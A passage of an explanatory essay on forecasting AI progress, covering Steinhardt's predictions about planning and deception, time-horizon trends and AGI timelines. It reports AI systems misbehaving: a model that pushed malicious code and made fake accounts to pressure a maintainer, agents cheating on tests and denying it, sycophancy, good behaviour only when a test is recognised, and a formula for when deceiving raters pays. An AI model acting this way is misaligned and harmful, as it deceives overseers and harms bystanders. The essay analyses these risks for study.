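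An invented example shows how the reversal can happen. Suppose each problem has five steps, and a written chain leads to the right answer only if every step is correct. A small model answers 20 percent of the problems correctly without writing out the steps. When it does write them out, it gets each step right 70 percent of the time, so it gets all five right only 17 percent of the time and does better answering directly. A larger model answers 40 percent correctly without writing out the steps. It gets each written step right 95 percent of the time, so its written chains succeed 77 percent of the time. Researchers who tested only the small model would have sound evidence that writing out the steps lowers accuracy, even though it raises the larger model's accuracy.

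Users made the switch to written steps by changing their prompts. Steinhardt thinks a model can also switch internally, and his example is the cleanup phase of grokking, when a network drops its memorised answers in favour of a general method. He admits that chain-of-thought prompting fits the rule about loss less well, which is why he needs the rule about heuristics. But explaining a case that its author already knew about is weak evidence for a rule. The real test is predicting new behaviour, and Steinhardt used the rule to make two predictions, one about planning and one about deception.

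A model that can represent plans will predict the next word better, because people write with a plan in mind, and stories and histories are full of characters who pursue plans. Reinforcement learning then rewards whole responses, which favours planning further ahead. Steinhardt worries that a system that considers a wider range of actions will find more ways to reward-hack, which means to score well by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured. For instance, an assistant told to maximise its user's success and well-being might gradually persuade the user to accept lower standards of success.

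He cites two experiments as early evidence. Pan and colleagues found that reward hacking emerged as agents became larger or trained for longer. Gao and colleagues found that a related problem, in which a system exploits errors in a model of human ratings, grows smoothly, so even his own evidence includes a case where the growth was not sudden. He thought it more likely than not that planning and deception would both lead to reward hacking in future models.

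### When deception pays

Steinhardt defines deception as fooling or manipulating the supervisor instead of doing the task, because this earns at least as much reward. The definition does not require intent. Models in 2023 already showed mild forms of deception, such as claiming to have no opinions. Perez and colleagues had found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's views, which is known as sycophancy. Steinhardt expected worse forms as models learned from more human ratings, which can reveal the raters' blind spots, and held longer conversations, which give them more information about the user.

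Stark deception, such as inventing facts, is risky for a model because a supervisor who notices it will give a very low rating. Steinhardt illustrates this with ratings from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive answer gets 6.5 if the supervisor doesn't notice and 1 if the supervisor does. If the deception succeeds with probability p, its average rating is

6.5p + 1·(1 − p) = 1 + 5.5p

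Deceiving averages more than 6 only if p, the chance of success, is above 5/5.5, or about 91 percent. A model that succeeds 90 percent of the time would average 5.95 by deceiving, so its best policy is never to try. At 92 percent it would average 6.06, and its best policy is always to deceive. This small gain in skill changes the model's behaviour completely, and a forecaster who counted deceptive answers would have found none before the change.

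Steinhardt points out that the real change would be less abrupt, because some cases are easier to deceive in than others. Suppose a model's chance of success is spread evenly across cases, from 10 points below its average to 10 points above. With an average of 80 percent, no case reaches the threshold. With an average of 85 percent, about 20 percent of cases do, and with an average of 90 percent, about 45 percent. The rate of deception therefore stays at zero for a long time, then rises steadily.

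The size of the reward should smooth the change further. At 92 percent, deception gains only 0.06 points on a seven-point scale, which would be hard to distinguish from noise during training. The advantage reaches half a point only when deception never fails. The calculation shows which policy is best, but how fast training moves towards that policy depends partly on how much better it is.

The threshold also depends on all three ratings. In general, deception pays when

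p > (honest − caught) / (undetected − caught)

The threshold falls from 91 to 36 percent if a task is so hard that an honest attempt gets only 3, and rises to 98 percent if an honest attempt gets 6.4. By this reasoning, deception should appear first on tasks that a model can't do properly.

Anyone who wants a warning should therefore track the chance that deception would succeed. A laboratory could instruct models to deceive its raters and record how often the raters fail to notice. That rate could rise for years even if models never deceived anyone unprompted. Fermi's team had a measure of this kind for their reactor, and Steinhardt wrote in 2022 that AI researchers still lacked one.

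### Does training find whatever lowers the loss?

The rule about loss and the argument for deceptive alignment both assume that training tends to find whatever would score well. One critic attacked this assumption in an online debate about deceptive alignment, writing that people describe a possible algorithm in English, think of another that would get a lower loss, and conclude that training will tend to produce the second. But training makes small local changes to the weights, and nothing guarantees that it will reach an algorithm just because somebody can describe it.

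The critic's best evidence is distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the output of a larger one. The small network can reach a much lower loss this way than by ordinary training. So weights with a lower loss existed, but ordinary training did not find them. Developers also often stop training before the loss has finished falling, to save computation.

A defender of the argument replied that training puts strong pressure on a model to perform well, even though a model can do so without thinking about training. The resulting algorithm depends on both the loss and inductive biases, which are the tendencies of training to favour some solutions over others. Since nobody knows the exact balance between them, the defender proposed assuming a certain level of performance and asking which algorithm reaches it most easily. The critic denied that anyone knows enough about training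 for this to be safe.

In the experiments on induction, models of many sizes learned to copy repeated text, which lowers the loss, but some small models never did, and neither did models whose training data had too little repetition. The rule is therefore useful for deciding which abilities to watch for. It gives much weaker reason to expect any one of them in a particular model, and weaker still to expect a complex strategy such as deceptive alignment, which requires several abilities at once.

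### Fake accounts in 2026

In 2023 Steinhardt imagined a case specific enough to check. A system with internet access has a supervisor with a false belief, and it gets higher ratings for agreeing with the supervisor and citing outside evidence. It might get the highest rating by creating fake accounts (sockpuppets), using them to post the false answer on a website, and linking to it. He noted that a system limited to producing text could not do this.

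In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did something similar during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. AISI had given the model a security challenge, with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a software project outside the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The incident caused no real-world harm. AISI's *Incident Report* counts unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Mythos 5, out of its 43, which leaves one among the other models' 79 runs.

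Steinhardt had named the method three years earlier, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating test scores. This is the best evidence so far that thought experiments can identify new behaviour, but it is a single success among an unknown number of imagined cases. People have also used fake accounts to win arguments since online forums began, so reasoning from the human anchor would have led to the same prediction. The motive also differed, because Steinhardt's system deceives the person who rates it, whereas Mythos 5 targeted a bystander while carrying out an assigned task.

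The incident does not fit his 91 percent threshold well either, since nothing suggests that the attempt was that likely to succeed. The general formula may explain why. If training scores an agent only on whether it solves the challenge, an honest failure and a failed deception both score zero. The threshold is then zero, so any chance of success makes deception worth trying. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5 learned its behaviour this way.

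The model may also have treated the people involved as part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated. But its justifications were invalid, and it often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. A simple misunderstanding therefore doesn't explain the behaviour well.

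### Cheating and capability

Cheating on tests is more common than attacks on bystanders, and closer to the reward hacking that Steinhardt predicted. In July 2026, AISI tested five leading models on security tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found that the cheating rate across 22 models fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent when the prompt forbade cheating and stated the consequences. The drop is consistent with models cheating less when the penalty for getting caught is higher, though a clear instruction might have the same effect without any such calculation.

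Steinhardt's prediction of reward hacking has plainly come true. It was not a bold one, because researchers had already seen the problem in smaller systems. A more demanding test is whether cheating increases as models become more capable, and here the evidence is mostly against a simple rise. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which an AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the full range:

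| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The strongest models cheat least, and newer models from Anthropic and Google cheat less than older ones from the same company. The estimates are imprecise (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent), but that can't explain a gap between 4 and 50 percent. The measure covers more than deception, since it also includes agents that overstep a boundary to finish a job.

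These rates contradict the idea that capability alone makes models cheat, but they don't refute the threshold argument. A more capable model is better at deceiving, which favours deception, but also better at doing the task honestly, which raises the threshold. On ordinary tasks the second effect could easily be larger. Developers have also had years to train against cheating. But because the threshold argument allows cheating to rise or fall with capability, it is hard to refute and gives forecasters little help without measurements of both effects.

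Results on harder tasks look less reassuring. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes security tests of an earlier version of the model at the top of Gray Swan's list, with another AI system simulating the surroundings. This earlier version took unsanctioned actions more often than two older OpenAI models. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such actions. The two sets of tests differ in too many ways to show whether the results differ because the later version improved or because the tasks were different.

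According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found newer models less aggressive than Mythos 5, but disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its score is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. A deceptively aligned model would behave this way, but so could a model with no long-term plan that has learned to be cautious in tests. Researchers could find out whether training or test awareness explains the lower aggression by testing models in settings the models can't distinguish from ordinary use, but this gets harder as models get better at noticing the difference.

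## Extrapolating from present systems to AGI

Most forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, extend trends in what present systems can do. They seldom rely on thought experiments alone. Steinhardt called pure trend extrapolation "self-defeating" as a way to predict the future, because one of the trends is that trends break more and more often. He limited this criticism to prediction, and granted that recent progress had made Engineering even more dominant as a way to build systems.

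The argument can't establish that trends will keep breaking, because that forecast also extends a trend, which by the same reasoning could break. Breaks are also much more likely to disrupt long forecasts than short ones. If breaks occur at random, on average once every T years, the chance that a trend lasts t years without one is e^(−t/T). The gaps between Steinhardt's four episodes were twenty years, five years and one year. Setting T to each of these in turn gives a two-year forecast a 90, 67 or 14 percent chance of avoiding a break. Even with an average of one break a year, a three-month forecast has a 78 percent chance. A forecaster who accepts the argument should therefore shorten the forecast or widen its range, but can still extrapolate.

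### Findings that survive new abilities

Later in his series, Steinhardt argued that empirical findings generalise surprisingly far, even to systems with abilities that nobody foresaw. He sees no contradiction with the earlier post, because although findings often generalise, researchers still have to work out which version of a finding will carry over and what could stop it.

One of Steinhardt's examples is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make a network get it wrong, such as a photograph changed too little for a person to notice. Researchers discovered these in 2013, a year after AlexNet. Developers later began training networks on general data before adapting them to a task, and few-shot learning appeared, but in 2022 he still knew of no network that was immune. The main partial remedy, training on altered inputs, was also the same for every network design.

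Another example is data efficiency. From about 2016, researchers found that a network already trained on general data needed fewer examples to learn a new task, and that more and better general data reduced the number further. Taken to its extreme, this trend leads to few-shot learning.

That example weakens the self-defeat argument, because Steinhardt had also counted few-shot learning among the changes that break trends. Few-shot learning looked abrupt on a plot of translation scores against model size, but it continued a trend in how many examples a network needs, so whether a change breaks a trend can depend on which trend the forecaster was following.

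He also predicted how networks would behave on inputs unlike anything in their training data. He rated them about 8 on a scale from 0 (random behaviour) to 10 (exactly what the developers intended), provided that their training data is varied and they are already very accurate on familiar inputs. A network trained on American photographs may not recognise a French street sign, but it will probably ignore the words or substitute a similar American sign. If there are few plausible mistakes, a little extra data is enough to rule them out.

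Researchers have had little time to test such claims in machine learning, so Steinhardt turned to biology. The phage group, whose members helped found molecular biology, chose to study viruses that attack bacteria because these were the simplest system available. Some biologists doubted that they could learn about complex organisms from anything so simple. The group's work led to the discovery of restriction enzymes, on which genetic engineering depends. Jacques Monod later worked out how genes switch each other on and off by studying the single-celled bacterium *E. coli*, and the essentials also hold in humans, who have about 30 trillion cells.

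Neural networks do not share a common ancestry, as all life does. Steinhardt partly accepts this objection but replies that shared ancestry did not make the group's bet look obvious at the time. He adds that findings generalise because of some mechanism, which people often recognise only afterwards.

A reader of the post raised a harder objection. The phage group already knew a good deal about humans and was looking for mechanisms that humans might share. Researchers who study today's networks to learn about AGI are more like aliens who study *E. coli* to learn about humans, whom they have never met. The aliens might conclude that humans reproduce by splitting in two and navigate by sensing chemicals. They would also be right about DNA, but they could not tell from the bacterium which of their conclusions held for humans.

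The objection shows that a finding needs an explanation before anyone can trust it in a new setting, not that findings fail to carry over. Machine-learning researchers are better placed than the aliens because they can examine intermediate cases. The models between the smallest network and the largest are like the organisms between the bacterium and the human. Anyone who studied those organisms in order would soon find that they don't all reproduce by splitting in two.

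In early 2022 Steinhardt proposed to test his optimism by whether researchers would find important, robust regularities in machine learning within five years, and whether these would survive repeated phase transitions. With a few months left, the result is mixed. Models with different designs have closely matching abilities when trained on the same data to the same loss, and the previous-token head appears before copying in several families of models. But these regularities concern the first stage of training, and the largest changes since 2022 came from reinforcement learning. Simple curves still don't describe most scores on downstream tasks.

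### Time horizons

The best-known trend across released models is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the way a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The curve has the form

odds of success = (H / t)^β

where t is the time a person needs, H is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off. At t = H the odds are even, so the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds on 90 percent of three-hour tasks, 80 percent of tasks that take just under seven hours, and 9 percent of 270-hour tasks. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people. It is not the length of time for which the model can work, and the model may finish much faster than a person.

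Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The rise from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours implies a slightly slower doubling time of about 4.2 months, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks. If doubling takes d months, the horizon after m more months is

H = 27 · 2^(m/d) hours

Another year of doubling every 3.6 months gives about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Doubling every seven months gives about 90 hours, or a little over two working weeks.

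This trend has already sped up once. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post from early 2026, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Extending the old rate from the start of 2024 would now give an estimate about 30 times too low. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets, but it had not slowed by November.

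Other forecasters also expected a slowdown too soon. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a Wharton team that fitted several curves to METR's data in early 2026 and predicted that the trend would level off. The next model released was well above their curve. Every exponential trend ends eventually, but the shape of the early data seldom shows when. The article recommends studying the process that produces the trend, as epidemiologists do when they estimate how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it.

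In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that she predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a middle range of 15 to 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and in March she called her forecast much too conservative. Yet METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original median, although METR had by then moved to harder tasks. The 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was weak evidence for abandoning the forecast.

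Estimates of long time horizons are so uncertain because few tasks are long enough to test them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Adding longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. At the same hourly cost, 50 tasks of 270 hours would take 27,000 hours and cost more than eight million dollars.

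The growth rate of models' time horizons is easier to establish than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too high or too low without changing the growth rate, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months. The analysis could not test whether METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

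Equal proportional increases in time horizon also aren't equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, it finds that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the earlier growth in horizons came from this easier range, which no longer helps frontier models.

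### Which abilities, and which failures

Even a perfect forecast of a 270-hour time horizon wouldn't show which abilities a model would have, such as choosing a good research question, persuading a stranger or planning ways around its developers' rules. It also wouldn't show what happens in the half of attempts that fail. One model might stop and report the problem, while another with the same horizon might delete a database.

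Two other tests show how differently abilities can develop over the same period. ARC-AGI-3 presents unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, and leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on that setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best score rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 41.3 percent in November 2026.

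Nobody could have predicted either November score by extending the earlier ones, which were close to zero. The time horizon rose steadily throughout, but forecasters had no rule for converting hours into points on each test. It is also surprising that models went from almost nothing to a high score faster on the ARC environments, which humans find easy, than on professional projects, which humans find hard.

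A computer can check the answers to the tests in METR's main set. This matters for forecasts because reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the measures on which progress has sped up are mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

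METR has added some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models therefore lag on this work but are improving, and the jump on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the results, is also evidence against a permanent gap.

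Agents do worse in real workplaces than the horizons suggest. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents, working unaided, completed 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That puts the horizon on such work at roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The share was 23 percent in March, so agents were improving quickly at this work too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

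Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap for reliable work. At an 80 percent success rate, he calculates that estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. He derived the METR estimates from a general index of capability, so the ratios depend on that conversion. They also depend on how many tasks are impossible as given, perhaps because a file is missing. If 15 percent of real tasks are like that, a model has to succeed on 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. Even so, a forecaster who assumes that METR's horizon describes ordinary work will overestimate what AI can do and how soon.

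The opposite mistake is to treat today's weaknesses as permanent. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* notes that economists began to describe AI systems as "prediction machines" between 2012 and 2019, when most successful systems did little except predict. Language models soon made that description too narrow. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini writes that five years earlier he was very wrong about how useful language models would become. These errors fit Steinhardt's warning better than any break in a trend does, because the forecasters assumed that later systems would have the same kinds of abilities as existing ones.

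### Forecasts of AGI

A forecaster needs a threshold to turn a trend into a date for AGI. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, first looked for the time horizon at which a company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of this threshold from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was using, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

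New evidence then sharply changed their forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that outcome below 4 percent.

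They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would more than satisfy the usual definition of AGI. Their methods give these dates for the superhuman researcher:

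| What they extrapolate | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent progress in judging which research is worth doing | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up that researchers report in their own work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because several methods rely on data from one company and the model's date depends directly on METR's estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The group has also erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to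 75 percent. By November, however, AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over AI research and build better AI systems, is a separate matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step of progress doubles the speed of research and the first step takes 12 months. If the steps stay equally hard, the next takes six months, then three, and any number of steps fits within 24 months. If each step requires 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the steps take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and so on, all within 48 months. If each requires twice as much work, every step takes 12 months and progress doesn't accelerate. A forecast of explosive progress therefore depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than the research gets harder.

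Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, had argued that such forecasts rest on implausible assumptions about growth. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a middle position, that the evidence strongly supports earlier automation of research but only moderately supports an explosion afterwards. More labour has already doubled the pace without running short of computation, which rules out the strongest claims about such limits. Progress could still slow later if computation does run short, or if the best new methods appear only when training runs get larger.

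Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace of change in society. A new drug, for instance, still has to go through years of clinical trials. Their argument is about effects on society, so it doesn't contradict an early date for AGI in a laboratory. Forecasters who agree about the technology can therefore disagree by decades about when most people will notice it.

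### Gradual or sudden

Narayanan expects slow change, with one exception. In the lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he said that his framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but thinks the term "recursive self-improvement" covers very different things. At one extreme, a system tries many small adjustments and keeps those that work, as automated tools have done for years. At the other, it replaces the creativity of every AI researcher in the world. Reaching the first would not imply reaching the second, and he doubts that either would automatically produce AGI.

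The exception makes Narayanan's framework harder to refute, since a sudden change would count as the case he excluded. But in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Cotra, he also named evidence that would change his mind. Cotra worried that companies would apply AI mainly to their own research, so that the outside world would see little until very capable systems arrived. She asked what he would think if companies' internal records showed AI systems acting as team leads, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money, and he said this would be very strong evidence. METR's assessment is the nearest thing so far to the inspection she described, but it measured the speed of research and not how much authority Anthropic had given its systems.

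Narayanan expects continuity partly because he thinks it is the default and partly because good measurement can make progress more continuous for observers. He adds that without continuity, arguments for burdensome precautions start to resemble arguments for preparing for aliens who might land tomorrow. This is a reason to want measurable warning signs before adopting a policy, but it isn't evidence that such signs will appear.

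Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had an older dispute on the same subject, about what the world will look like just before very powerful AI. Christiano expected a gradual approach. In 2018 he defined this to mean that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even his gradual scenario would be unprecedented.

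Yudkowsky argued that a few missing pieces could combine to produce a very capable system without a period in which slightly worse ones were in use. He pointed to human evolution, in which a modest change to an ape's brain eventually led to spacecraft, though slightly smaller brains had not led to slightly worse spacecraft. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for technology, whereas companies are trying hard to make AI useful, so somebody will usually build and sell a slightly worse version first. They disagree largely about whether partial versions of the crucial abilities have any value.

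In early 2022 Christiano gave an AI system an 8 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky was closer, but he had given this outcome about twice the probability Christiano had, so it is only modest evidence for his view. It also bears more on how fast AI improves than on whether it improves suddenly. A Google system had reached the silver-medal standard a year earlier, and Christiano expects slightly worse versions like this to come first.

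Christiano now expects much faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause until alignment and security improve. If progress is that fast, his economic criterion for a gradual approach is unlikely to be met, because world output is growing by far less than 19 percent a year. Capabilities could still have risen steadily. Companies may have used them for AI research before the rest of the economy had time to adapt, as Cotra feared.

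Some of this disagreement may have no factual answer. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale with equal steps, unlike temperature, which has degrees Celsius. Without such a scale, nobody can say whether general capability is growing exponentially or has made a large leap, because stretching the scale turns one into the other. The same applies to test scores, as the argument about exact match showed. Questions about real quantities avoid the problem. For example, how many months will pass between the first AI system that attempts a certain kind of cyberattack and the first that usually succeeds, and could defenders prepare in that time?

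### Whether safety findings carry over

Safety researchers need to know which of their findings will still hold for much more capable systems. Steinhardt was optimistic about one important case, whether a network learns to do what people want or to fool the people who rate it. He thought that if networks generalise in only a few plausible ways, doing what people want is probably one of them, and developers need only a little information to select it. Ratings alone can't supply that information, but he hoped better tools for inspecting a network's internal workings could.

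His point about mechanisms helps sort the findings. Reward hacking comes from a gap between what developers reward and what they want, and making a model more capable doesn't close that gap. The problem has therefore carried over from small agents to the models of 2026. But current models differ widely in how often they cheat, so a laboratory can expect the problem to persist but can't infer its rate from an older model.

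Good behaviour in tests is a less secure finding, since models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Inspecting a network's internal workings could also fail, because a deceptive system much more intelligent than its developers might change its internal representations to defeat their tools. Steinhardt accepts this and says that developers would already have lost once such a system existed. He wants them to use findings from present systems to keep training from ever producing one, which works only if those findings hold for the systems developed before that point.

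Narayanan relies on a similar continuity when he suggests that society can build defences against weak systems and strengthen them as the systems improve. He thinks a safety measure that prevents all trouble until it fails could leave people with no practice when they face a strong system. Cotra doubts that such practice would be enough, because many misaligned systems might cooperate against human control. Defenders who had faced only weak systems that can't coordinate would have no experience of this.
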